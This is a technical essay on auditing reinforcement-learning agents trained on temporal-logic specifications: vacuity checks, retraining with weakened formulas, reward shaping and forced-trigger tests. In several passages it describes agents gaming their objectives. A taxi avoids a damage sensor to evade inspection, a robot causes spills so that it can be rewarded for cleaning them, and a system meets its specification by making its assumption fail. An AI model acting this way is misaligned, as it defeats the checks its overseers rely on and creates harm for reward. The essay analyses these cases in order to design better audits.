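High vacuity can also be desirable when the trigger does occur. In Absent Supervisor, replacing supervisor_absent with true gives a formula that forbids the punishment tile at all times. An agent that always takes the longer path satisfies this formula in every episode, so supervisor_absent has a vacuity of 1. The designers wanted this result because the supervisor's absence should make no difference to the agent's behavior.

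The formula alone doesn't determine which triggers a policy should avoid. The rule about visitors has the same logical form as the earlier one about mopping up spills, but a robot should avoid spills, whereas one that avoids visitors is useless. In Taxi, the answer depends on what the maintenance warning marks. If it marks a road that damages the car, the taxi should avoid it, but if it marks a sensor that detects existing damage, avoiding it means evading an inspection. The designer therefore has to specify, for each trigger, whether it should occur, should not occur or doesn't matter.

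Even when an agent is right to avoid a situation, its response to that situation remains untested. A careful robot may still spill something if a person bumps into it, and an audit without spills provides no evidence that the robot can mop one up.

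## Testing whether a clause shaped training

Conditional vacuity shows whether a clause mattered on a finished policy's traces, but not whether it influenced what the agent learned. In FrozenLake, the reset clause mattered for 21 agents whose reward ignored the formula. Conversely, an agent may learn to avoid a trigger because it would struggle with the obligation that follows. The obligation is then idle on every trace, even though it is the reason for the agent's route.

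An obvious way to test whether a clause influenced training is to weaken it, retrain and compare the policies. This test changes the formula before training, whereas a behaviour coverage check changes the decisions of a finished policy. In the FrozenLake example, replacing reset with true makes the rule trivially true and leaves F goal ∧ G ¬hole. If agents trained on this formula behave differently, that would suggest, but not prove, that the reset clause shaped training.

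Developers use the same method on other kinds of reward. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) retrained a four-billion-parameter language model with each of five reward components set to zero in turn. Removing the component for tool arguments lowered the score on one benchmark by 4.2 points and raised the score on another.

### When two objectives share a perfect policy

Bacchiani proves that this test can mislead when the reward depends only on satisfaction. His Theorem 1 shows that if every trace satisfying one formula also satisfies a weaker one, any policy that satisfies the stronger formula with probability 1 is optimal for both training objectives.

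Let R be the reward for satisfaction under sparse acceptance. A policy's expected return is then R times its satisfaction probability, so it can't exceed R. A policy that satisfies the stronger formula with certainty also satisfies the weaker one with certainty, so it earns the maximum, R, under both objectives.

Both eight-move paths in FrozenLake are optimal under the original formula and under the weakened one. If agents trained on the original formula avoid act, while agents trained on the weakened one go through act and reset, the difference may come only from how the learner broke a tie. Finding no difference also proves little, because the learner may settle on the same path under both formulas.

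In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, some plan satisfies any satisfiable formula with certainty, so the theorem always applies there. Any two formulas share an optimum if one policy can satisfy both with certainty, even if neither formula entails the other. This generalisation follows directly from the proof, but Bacchiani does not state it. An auditor can check whether such a policy exists by computing the highest probability of satisfying both formulas on a product MDP that tracks the two monitors.

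### Why shaping doesn't change the optima

Bacchiani's Lemma 1 extends the theorem to acceptance-distance shaping. His version gives each product state s a potential Φ(t, s) at step t and pays the agent the change in potential at every step. Over an episode, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

Σ [Φ(t+1, sₜ₊₁) − Φ(t, sₜ)] = Φ(H, s_H) − Φ(0, s₀).

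The policy can't affect the starting term. The final potential is a if the trace satisfies the formula and a lower value b if it does not. With satisfaction probability P and an average starting potential Φ₀, the expected return is

R·P + a·P + b·(1 − P) − Φ₀ = (b − Φ₀) + (R + a − b)·P.

This rises with P, so the shaped reward and sparse acceptance have the same optimal policies.

In the request rule, suppose the potential is 0 in the clear state and −1 in the owing state. An agent that makes a request and obtains the grant two steps later receives shaping rewards of −1, 0 and +1, for a total of 0. An agent that never makes a request also receives 0, so a granted request carries no net penalty. If the agent were instead rewarded for every step in the clear state, it would permanently lose the rewards for the steps it spent in the owing state.

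The shaping rewards cancel exactly only without discounting, as in all of Bacchiani's experiments. At γ = 0.9, the same three rewards add up to −1 + 0.81 = −0.19, a small penalty for making a request. The standard form of potential-based shaping uses γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, which makes the total 0.

According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the term left over at the end of the episode must not depend on the agent's actions, and designers usually ensure this by setting the final potential to zero. Thomas and colleagues list a final potential not fixed to zero among real faults in reinforcement learning programs. Bacchiani's final potential depends on the agent's actions, but only through acceptance, which already triggers the sparse reward.

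The lemma would fail if unsuccessful traces ended with different potentials. Suppose R = 1 and a = 0, and a failed trace ends with a potential of −1 if it was far from acceptance and −0.1 if it was close. A policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise ends far from acceptance has an expected return of 0, before the starting term. One that succeeds 45% of the time and otherwise ends close to acceptance has an expected return of 0.395, so the policy that satisfies the formula less often gets the higher return.

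Bacchiani also excludes shaping that isn't based on a potential. If a designer rewards the agent for moving closer to acceptance but doesn't penalize it for moving away, an agent under the request rule can earn bonuses by repeatedly making a request and obtaining the grant. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested such a one-sided bonus on grid navigation, and none of their 20 runs with it learned the task.

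### Tie-breaking can still be an effect of the clause

Bacchiani concludes that a difference between the two groups of policies may be "only tie-breaking" and not evidence of a causal effect. That is right with one run per objective, but when 50 runs per objective show a consistent difference, chance is a poor explanation, and the change of formula probably affected what the agents learned. The change may have worked through the episodes the agents happened to find rewarding early in training, rather than by making one finished policy better than another.

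His own FrozenLake result depends on this kind of inference. Sparse acceptance and shaping have the same optimal policies, yet he attributes the gap in avoidance between them to the reward. Accepting that comparison while dismissing a similar one between two formulas would be inconsistent.

Other work also shows that objectives with the same optimum can produce different learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained PPO agents that could see only nearby cells to cross a grid with a line of lava. They compared two potentials that left the optimal policy essentially unchanged. Agents learned faster when the potential measured the shortest walkable path to the goal. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. AutoSpec, a framework by Verma and coauthors, relies on the same possibility when it searches for a stronger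 specification that entails the original and gives the learner more guidance.

The theorem implies that when a perfect policy exists for both formulas, a difference after retraining doesn't show that the clause made the observed behaviour more rewarding.

Training each original agent and its altered counterpart from the same random seed, as Thomas and colleagues do, can remove some of the noise. If both agents observe the same monitor states, then under sparse acceptance the two runs stay identical until the first episode that satisfies the weaker formula but not the stronger one. In FrozenLake, that is an episode that crosses act, never resets and still reaches the goal safely. If no such episode occurs, the clause had no effect on that run. If one does, the runs may diverge, but the size of the divergence is a poor measure of the clause's importance, because one changed reward can alter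 everything the agent explores afterwards. This test follows from the definition of the reward and is not a published method.

### When the optima come apart

The theorem requires a policy that satisfies the stronger formula with certainty. Suppose an agent must choose between two routes under the formula F goal ∧ G(act → F reset). The first route passes through a state where act holds and always reaches the goal, but the agent resets only 70% of the time. The second avoids act but crosses thin ice, so the agent reaches the goal only 80% of the time. Weakening reset to true reduces the formula to F goal.

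| Training formula | Route through act | Route across the ice | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| F goal ∧ G(act → F reset) | 0.7 | 0.8 | ice |
| F goal | 1 | 0.8 | act |

Each objective has a single best route, and no mixture of routes does better. If agents trained to convergence cross the ice under the first formula and take the act route under the second, tie-breaking can't explain the change. The agents trained on the full formula also have a conditional vacuity of 1 for reset, because they never touch act. This means the clause made no difference on their successful traces, even though it determined their route.

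The optima differ whenever the chance of crossing the ice safely is between 70% and 100%, but a near-tie can be as hard to interpret as a tie. If the ice holds 99.9% of the time, the weakened formula favours the act route by only 0.001. A learner would fall through about once in a thousand crossings, and training might end before it learned to prefer the act route.

Adding task reward can also make the best policies under the two formulas differ, even when the agent can satisfy the stronger formula with certainty. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for satisfying the formula, loses 3 for resetting after act and loses 2 for avoiding act. Under the full formula, the best policy avoids act and earns 8. Under the weakened formula, it crosses act without resetting and earns 10. Weakening the formula and retraining is therefore most informative about clauses that reduce the reward the agent can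 earn.

The theorem also does not cover discounted rewards for visits to accepting states, because a policy that satisfies the formula with certainty may not be optimal under these rewards. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024), which trains one agent to follow many LTL formulas, shows this with a version of the earlier example from Voloshin and colleagues.

### Screening the altered formulas

Before trusting any retraining experiment, Bacchiani screens each altered formula, or mutant, for three defects:

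- It collapses to a constant. Either weakening of the request rule on its own gives a formula that is always true, which leaves the agent nothing to learn.
- It collides with the mutant of another occurrence, so the experiment can't tell the two occurrences apart.
- It is equivalent to the original in this environment, because no trace that the environment can produce satisfies one and not the other.

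The FrozenLake formula illustrates the last two defects. The table lists the formula's weakenings, worked out by hand on the assumption that the episode ends when the agent falls into a hole or reaches the goal, as in the standard game.

| Occurrence | Replaced with | Weakened formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | true | G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset) | an agent can satisfy it without reaching the goal |
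| hole | false | F goal ∧ G(act → F reset) | equivalent in this environment |
| act | false | F goal ∧ G ¬hole | collides with reset |
| reset | true | F goal ∧ G ¬hole | collides with act |

Weakening the trigger of a conditional rule always has the same effect as weakening its response, because either change removes the whole rule. An auditor can still test whether the rule as a whole shaped training, but not which half did.

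Thomas and colleagues also discard mutants that are probably equivalent to the original, but only after training. They replay each pair of agents on the situations used in training and keep the mutant only if it does significantly worse than the original in at least half of the pairs, leaving out pairs where the original did worse. This rule suits their purpose of finding faults that a good test suite should detect. An auditor studying a clause's influence can't use it, because it would discard every case in which weakening the clause had no effect, and no effect may be the correct finding.

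### The audit of published specifications

Bacchiani applied the formula-based checks to 149 formulas from DeepLTL and 24 tasks for reward machines. The 173 specifications contain 4,526 occurrences.

| Result | Occurrences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Collides with another mutant | 3,482 | 77% |
| Necessary at the root | 1,297 | 29% |
| Survives the syntactic screen | 631 | 14% |

The counts sum to 5,410 because the categories overlap. If the occurrences that pass every check have neither flag, at least 884 occurrences have both. Bacchiani adds that no occurrence in the three DeepLTL files passes every check, so any that pass must come from the reward-machine tasks.

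The high collision rate may be largely due to the audit's counting method. An average of 26 occurrences per specification suggests that the audit counts compound subformulas such as F c as well as single propositions such as c. Replacing c with true turns F c into F true, which is equivalent to true, so this mutant collides with the one that replaces all of F c with true. By the same reasoning, any unnegated occurrence directly under "always" or "eventually" collides with the larger subformula that contains it. These collisions matter little to an auditor who wants to know whether the requirement "eventually c" influenced training, because both mutants remove exactly that requirement.

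Despite the 77% figure, the audit therefore supports only the conclusion that automatic weakening, one occurrence at a time, often produces redundant or uninformative experiments. Bacchiani trained no agents on these specifications, so the audit doesn't show how often retraining on a weakened formula would give a misleading result.

He also found no clean candidate in his own benchmark tasks, and says Theorem 1 predicts this. But he rejected those candidates because of collisions and equivalence in the environment, and the theorem, which concerns optimal policies, predicts neither.

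### A control with opposite objectives

Bacchiani ran a positive control, an experiment with an effect that a working method should detect. In FrozenLake, he trained 50 agents to visit the act cell and 50 to avoid it, using sparse acceptance. No trace can satisfy both objectives, so no policy can be perfect for both. The best task return is the same for both objectives. Every agent learned the objective it was trained on.

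The test compared how often the two groups of policies visited each state, using squared maximum mean discrepancy. This measure adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups, so it is close to zero when the groups behave alike. The result was 0.618 (p = 0.0005), above the 0.026 threshold for differences that random seeds alone would produce.

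The value 0.618 should be interpreted relative to the threshold. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) warns that these values aren't comparable across kernels, the functions that define similarity, so 0.618 is not a general measure of how large the influence was. The p-value understates how completely the groups separated. If it comes from shuffling runs between the groups, as is usual for this test, 0.0005 is the smallest value that 1,999 shuffles can produce. Every agent in one group visited act and none in the other did, and a random division of the 100 runs would separate them this completely with probability below 10⁻²⁸.

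This outcome was almost guaranteed once the agents had learned their objectives, since one group had to visit a cell that the other had to avoid. The control confirms that the objective can determine behaviour and that Bacchiani's measure detects the difference. It doesn't show that the reset clause in the original formula had any influence, because the experiment never varied that clause. The control also doesn't show that the method would detect a clause that changes the behaviour of only some agents.

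A harder control would use an effect of known but moderate size. Suppose a clause raised the share of agents that avoid the act from 57%, the rate under the task reward alone, to 67%. With 50 runs per group, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the change only about 18% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 370 runs per group.

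## Tests and objectives that make the trigger occur

An audit that finds a policy avoiding the trigger doesn't show how the policy would behave if the trigger occurred. The least intrusive way to find out is to test the unchanged policy in episodes where the trigger has already occurred. An auditor can also train a second agent to show that the obligation can be met, and a designer can change the objective and retrain the original agent.

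### Forced-trigger tests

A forced-trigger test measures the discharge rate from states where the trigger has just occurred. The auditor either starts the simulator in such a state or has the environment produce the trigger, for example by sending a visitor to ring the bell.

Software testers do something similar when they choose an input to exercise an unused part of a specification. Ball and Kupferman describe a program that should replace every 01 in a string with 21. The input 01101000 runs every branch of the program and produces the correct output. But it never uses the specification's separate case for a 01 that follows another 0. The simplest input that should use that case is 001, and the program returns 001 instead of 021.

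If the model is known, the auditor can use the values Wₜ(s, q) from the behaviour coverage check. For the request rule, the discharge rate from a forced start in state s at step t is Wₜ(s, owing), and the auditor averages this over the chosen starts. If the model is unknown, the auditor runs episodes from those starts and counts the discharges.

In a hypothetical example, a robot satisfies the request rule in all 1,000 ordinary episodes because it never lets a request occur. The auditor then runs 300 episodes that begin just after a request.

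| Where the robot starts | Episodes | Requests granted | Best rate any policy could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the storeroom | 100 | 62 | 99% |
| In the hall | 100 | 21 | 95% |
| In the far office | 100 | 4 | 40% |

Satisfaction falls from 1.0 to 0.29. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a robot that starts in the far office often has too little time left to satisfy the specification. The best possible policy would average 0.78, so the fair comparison is between 0.29 and 0.78.

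Forced starts also require far fewer episodes. At a trigger rate of 0.001, showing that the discharge rate is at least 99% takes about 300,000 ordinary episodes but only about 300 forced ones, provided that none fails. The result applies only to the auditor's chosen mix of starts. This robot could score anywhere from 4% to 62% depending on that mix, so the auditor should report results for each kind of start separately.

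If requests occur in 10% of working episodes and the forced starts resemble them, the robot will satisfy the rule in about 93% of all working episodes.

### Starts outside the training data

An agent that avoids the trigger gets little practice in the states that follow it, so its tabular values there may still be at their initial settings. If those values are all zero, the forced test measures how the program breaks ties. Because Bacchiani's learner keeps separate values for each step, even an agent that practised responding at step 3 may have learned nothing about responding at step 12. A neural network would generalise from states it has visited, perhaps wrongly. A low score therefore shows that the policy is unreliable after a trigger, but not that training taught it to ignore requests.

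An auditor who sets the simulator's state by hand may also create a start that could never arise, such as a robot in the far office with a battery too weak to have got there. Failure from such a start is not evidence of how the policy handles real requests. If the policy has memory, that memory may hold no record of a request that supposedly happened before the episode began. If the policy observes the monitor's state, as Bacchiani's agents do, the auditor must set that state to owing as well.

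A safer method is to have another controller bring about the trigger through ordinary actions and then hand control to the audited policy. The policy then starts from a state that the environment can produce, although that state may still never have occurred in its training.

### Witness-seeking policies

A second agent can act as this controller if it learns to satisfy the formula while violating its strengthened version, φ ∧ ¬φ′. By the definition of a witness, every trace that satisfies this combined formula is one. For the reset clause in FrozenLake, the combined formula simplifies to

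F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset) ∧ F act.

The agent must reach the goal safely, enter an act cell and later reset. The corresponding formula for the request rule is G(req → F grant) ∧ F req.

Model checkers find witnesses in a similar way. The user asks the tool to prove that no witness exists, and any counterexample is a witness. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying the security of chips, restates this result and adds that deciding whether an LTL formula has such a witness is PSPACE-complete.

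If the second agent succeeds, non-vacuous satisfaction is possible, and its success rate gives an upper bound on the environmental floor. If it produces a witness with probability w, it satisfies the original formula with probability at least w, and its conditional vacuity is at most 1 − w. If an agent produces witnesses in 90% of episodes, the floor at η = 0.9 is therefore at most 0.1. This bound follows from the ratio identity and is not a published result.

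If the agent fails, the auditor can't conclude that the task is impossible unless the search was exact. In the Shield grids, for example, an auditor who had tried only sparse acceptance might have called the task impossible, although all of Bacchiani's learners succeeded with acceptance-distance shaping. The combined formula is harder to satisfy than the original, so a learner may find its first reward even later. Shaping is a sensible default because Bacchiani's version leaves the best policies unchanged.

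When the transition probabilities are known, the auditor can search exactly with a model checker such as Storm, which can compute the highest probability with which any policy satisfies the combined formula. Volk and colleagues show how to extract a policy that achieves this maximum. If the maximum is zero, no witness exists in that model.

A witness-seeking agent provides evidence only about the environment, so the audited policy may still be unable to reset. To test the policy, the auditor can run the witness-seeking agent until the trigger occurs, hand control to the policy, and compare how often the agent and the policy each fulfill the obligation from that point.

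### Adding the trigger as a goal

A designer who doesn't want the original agent to avoid the trigger can train it on the same combined formula. For the request rule, this means adding F req. With trigger rate t and discharge rate d, the satisfaction probability changes from 1 − t(1 − d) to t·d, so it drops from 1 to 0 for a policy that never triggers the rule.

Researchers have added similar requirements in synthesis, which builds a system automatically from its specification. *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (2017) requires at least one interesting witness for each strengthened version of the specification. *Vacuity in Synthesis* points out that a system can pass the vacuity check even when more interesting systems exist, and aims for a system that is as non-vacuous as possible. One witness proves little about a stochastic policy, so a learner's objective has to reward the probability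 of producing a witness.

The added goal can make an agent cause emergencies in order to resolve them. Under

G(spill → F mopped) ∧ F spill,

a robot that never spills anything earns nothing, while one that tips over a bucket and mops up earns the full reward. If satisfaction pays R and the spill costs c in task reward, the robot gains by spilling whenever R·d is greater than c. With R = 100 and d = 0.95, it will cause any mess that costs less than 95. A designer who raises R because the robot neglects spills will make it willing to cause worse ones. One small spill also satisfies the formula, so the robot may never learn to deal with a large one.

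The rule's syntax doesn't show whether its trigger is desirable, like a visitor, or undesirable, like a spill. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) notes that the non-vacuous method generates its examples directly from the specification's syntax, and suggests asking the user whether they are desirable. A designer should likewise check that a trigger is desirable before using F to require that it eventually occur.

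A different problem arises when the agent can't produce the trigger. Suppose requests arrive in 30% of episodes and the formula also requires the agent to reach a goal. No policy can satisfy the new formula in more than 30% of episodes. In the rest, the agent gets no reward whatever it does, so once it can tell that no request will come, it has no reason to reach the goal or avoid holes.

When the designer wants the agent to avoid a trigger but also to cope if it occurs, a better solution is to begin a share f of training episodes just after the trigger. With sparse acceptance and a reward of 1, the expected return is

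(1 − f)·[1 − t(1 − d)] + f·d_F,

where d_F is the discharge rate from the forced starts. The robot can maximise both parts by avoiding spills in ordinary episodes and mopping up well in forced ones. It gets no extra reward for causing a spill. This follows from the formula for satisfaction probability, and Bacchiani did not test it.

### Optimising discharge given a trigger

The designer could instead maximise the discharge rate. This rate is a conditional probability, so it is undefined for an agent that never triggers the rule. Češka and colleagues therefore take the maximum only over policies that meet the condition with a probability above zero. This excludes policies that never trigger the rule, but still allows those that trigger it with a very small probability.

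Suppose a bell rings once per episode, and answering it counts as the request. The storeroom has the item in 60% of episodes, and the robot can see whether it does before deciding whether to answer. If the item is there, the robot always delivers it.

| What the robot does | Rule alone | Rule and F req | Discharge given a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every bell | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Answers only when the item is there | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
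| Answers one in a thousand of those bells | 1 | 0.0006 | 1 |
| Never answers | 1 | 0 | undefined |

The conditional objective gives a perfect score to a robot that answers six bells in ten thousand. Adding F req corrects this, but it doesn't distinguish a robot that answers every bell from one that ignores the visitors it can't serve. A designer can combine the conditional objective with a minimum trigger rate. A minimum of 0.5 rules out the robot that answers six bells in ten thousand, and raising it to 1 also rules out the one that ignores some visitors.

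The standard algorithms show why the conditional objective favours easy cases. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) outlines a method by Baier and colleagues that restarts an episode once it can no longer meet the condition. Maximising the conditional probability then becomes maximising an ordinary probability of reaching a goal, which takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. An episode without a trigger carries no penalty in this restarted process, so the agent can keep waiting for an easy case.

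Češka and colleagues' alternative builds such a policy directly. It identifies the region in which the agent can still ensure that the condition never occurs, and chooses a single exit from it. Everywhere else in the region, the policy takes only actions that keep the agent inside, and it needs only a nonzero probability of reaching the exit. The policy must also remember whether the condition or the goal has already occurred. For the request rule, the monitor states silent, owing and settled record this. According to *noDice* (2026), a paper on probabilistic programs, the restart method and a bisection method are the two generic algorithms for this problem, and Storm now includes the bisection method.

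Some designers may also care how quickly the agent responds. Minimising the average delay among triggered episodes is much harder. The restart method doesn't work for conditional averages of accumulated reward, and Češka and colleagues report that deciding whether such an average can exceed a threshold is PSPACE-complete even in models without cycles. Setting a deadline, such as requiring a grant within five steps, keeps the objective a probability.

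The agent cannot select easy cases if it cannot influence the condition. In *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments*, Almagor and Kupferman (2016) study systems that maximise how well they satisfy a specification on average, given an assumption about the environment. The assumption may mention only the system's inputs and must have a probability above zero. It therefore holds equally often for every system, so a system can raise its conditional score only by responding better to those inputs.

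In one of their examples, a server sends messages over a channel that is noisy with probability p. The noise can change only after every second message. A plain message scores 1 on a clean channel and 0 on a noisy one, while an encoded message always scores 3/4. A server that sends one plain message, then encodes the next if the channel was noisy, scores 1 − 5p/8 on average, compared with 1 − p for one that never encodes. At p = 0.2, these scores are 0.875 and 0.8. The server can't control when noise occurs.

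Almagor and Kupferman's problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, with or without an added assumption, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. This is consistent with Baier and colleagues' polynomial bound, which applies when the MDP is already given, whereas Almagor and Kupferman start from a formula and may have to build an enormous MDP.

### Who controls the trigger

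The right response to avoidance depends on who controls the trigger and whether the designer accepts avoidance. An auditor with a model can find out who controls it by computing the lowest and highest trigger rates that any policy can achieve. The environment controls whether the trigger occurs if the two rates are equal, and the agent does if they are 0% and 100%. If people sometimes bump into even a careful robot, its spill rate might range from 2% to 100%, so the robot and the environment both have some control. The auditor should compute these rates separately for each kind of trigger, because an agent that can't avoid bells may still choose which one to answer.

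| Who controls the trigger | Avoidance is acceptable | Avoidance is not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | keep the objective | add the trigger as a goal, with a minimum rate for each kind |
| The environment | the agent can't avoid it, so train with more frequent triggers | the same |
| Both | keep the objective, but start some training episodes after a trigger | redefine the trigger as an event that the agent can't influence |

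This rule is a proposal based on the arguments above, and nobody appears to have tested it. When the environment controls the trigger, t is fixed, so maximising satisfaction of a single rule already maximises the discharge rate. Training can still fail if triggers are rare. At t = 0.001, an agent that meets every obligation scores only 0.001 higher than one that meets none, so more frequent triggers would strengthen the learning signal.

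When the agent and the environment both control the trigger and avoidance is unacceptable, the designer can move the trigger to an earlier event. A robot can avoid hearing a bell by staying out of earshot, but it can't stop a visitor from arriving. Under G(visitor → F grant), staying out of earshot breaks the rule. Almagor and Kupferman likewise restrict their assumptions to inputs. They also mention earlier work on the same kind of evasion, in which a system meets its specification by making the assumption fail.

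Bacchiani advises retraining a policy that is more vacuous than its equals, regardless of who controls the trigger. This advice is right only when avoiding the trigger is unacceptable. He also tells engineers to add tests that force the trigger, because the vacuous policy "has not shown how it behaves when that clause matters". That reason applies whoever controls the trigger. If the task reward and the formula favour different policies, he recommends resolving the conflict before comparing their vacuity. A designer should also resolve it before adding the trigger as a goal, because the task reward may still outweigh the new formula.

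The two approaches differ most when every policy avoids the trigger, as in Taxi. Bacchiani advises engineers to document the clause's role as a property of the environment and not to credit the learner with it, and he doesn't call for forced tests. But if a maintenance warning could also come on during ordinary driving, all 15 taxis might ignore it. An auditor couldn't tell this from their agreement in training, so the auditor should force the warning in Taxi as well.
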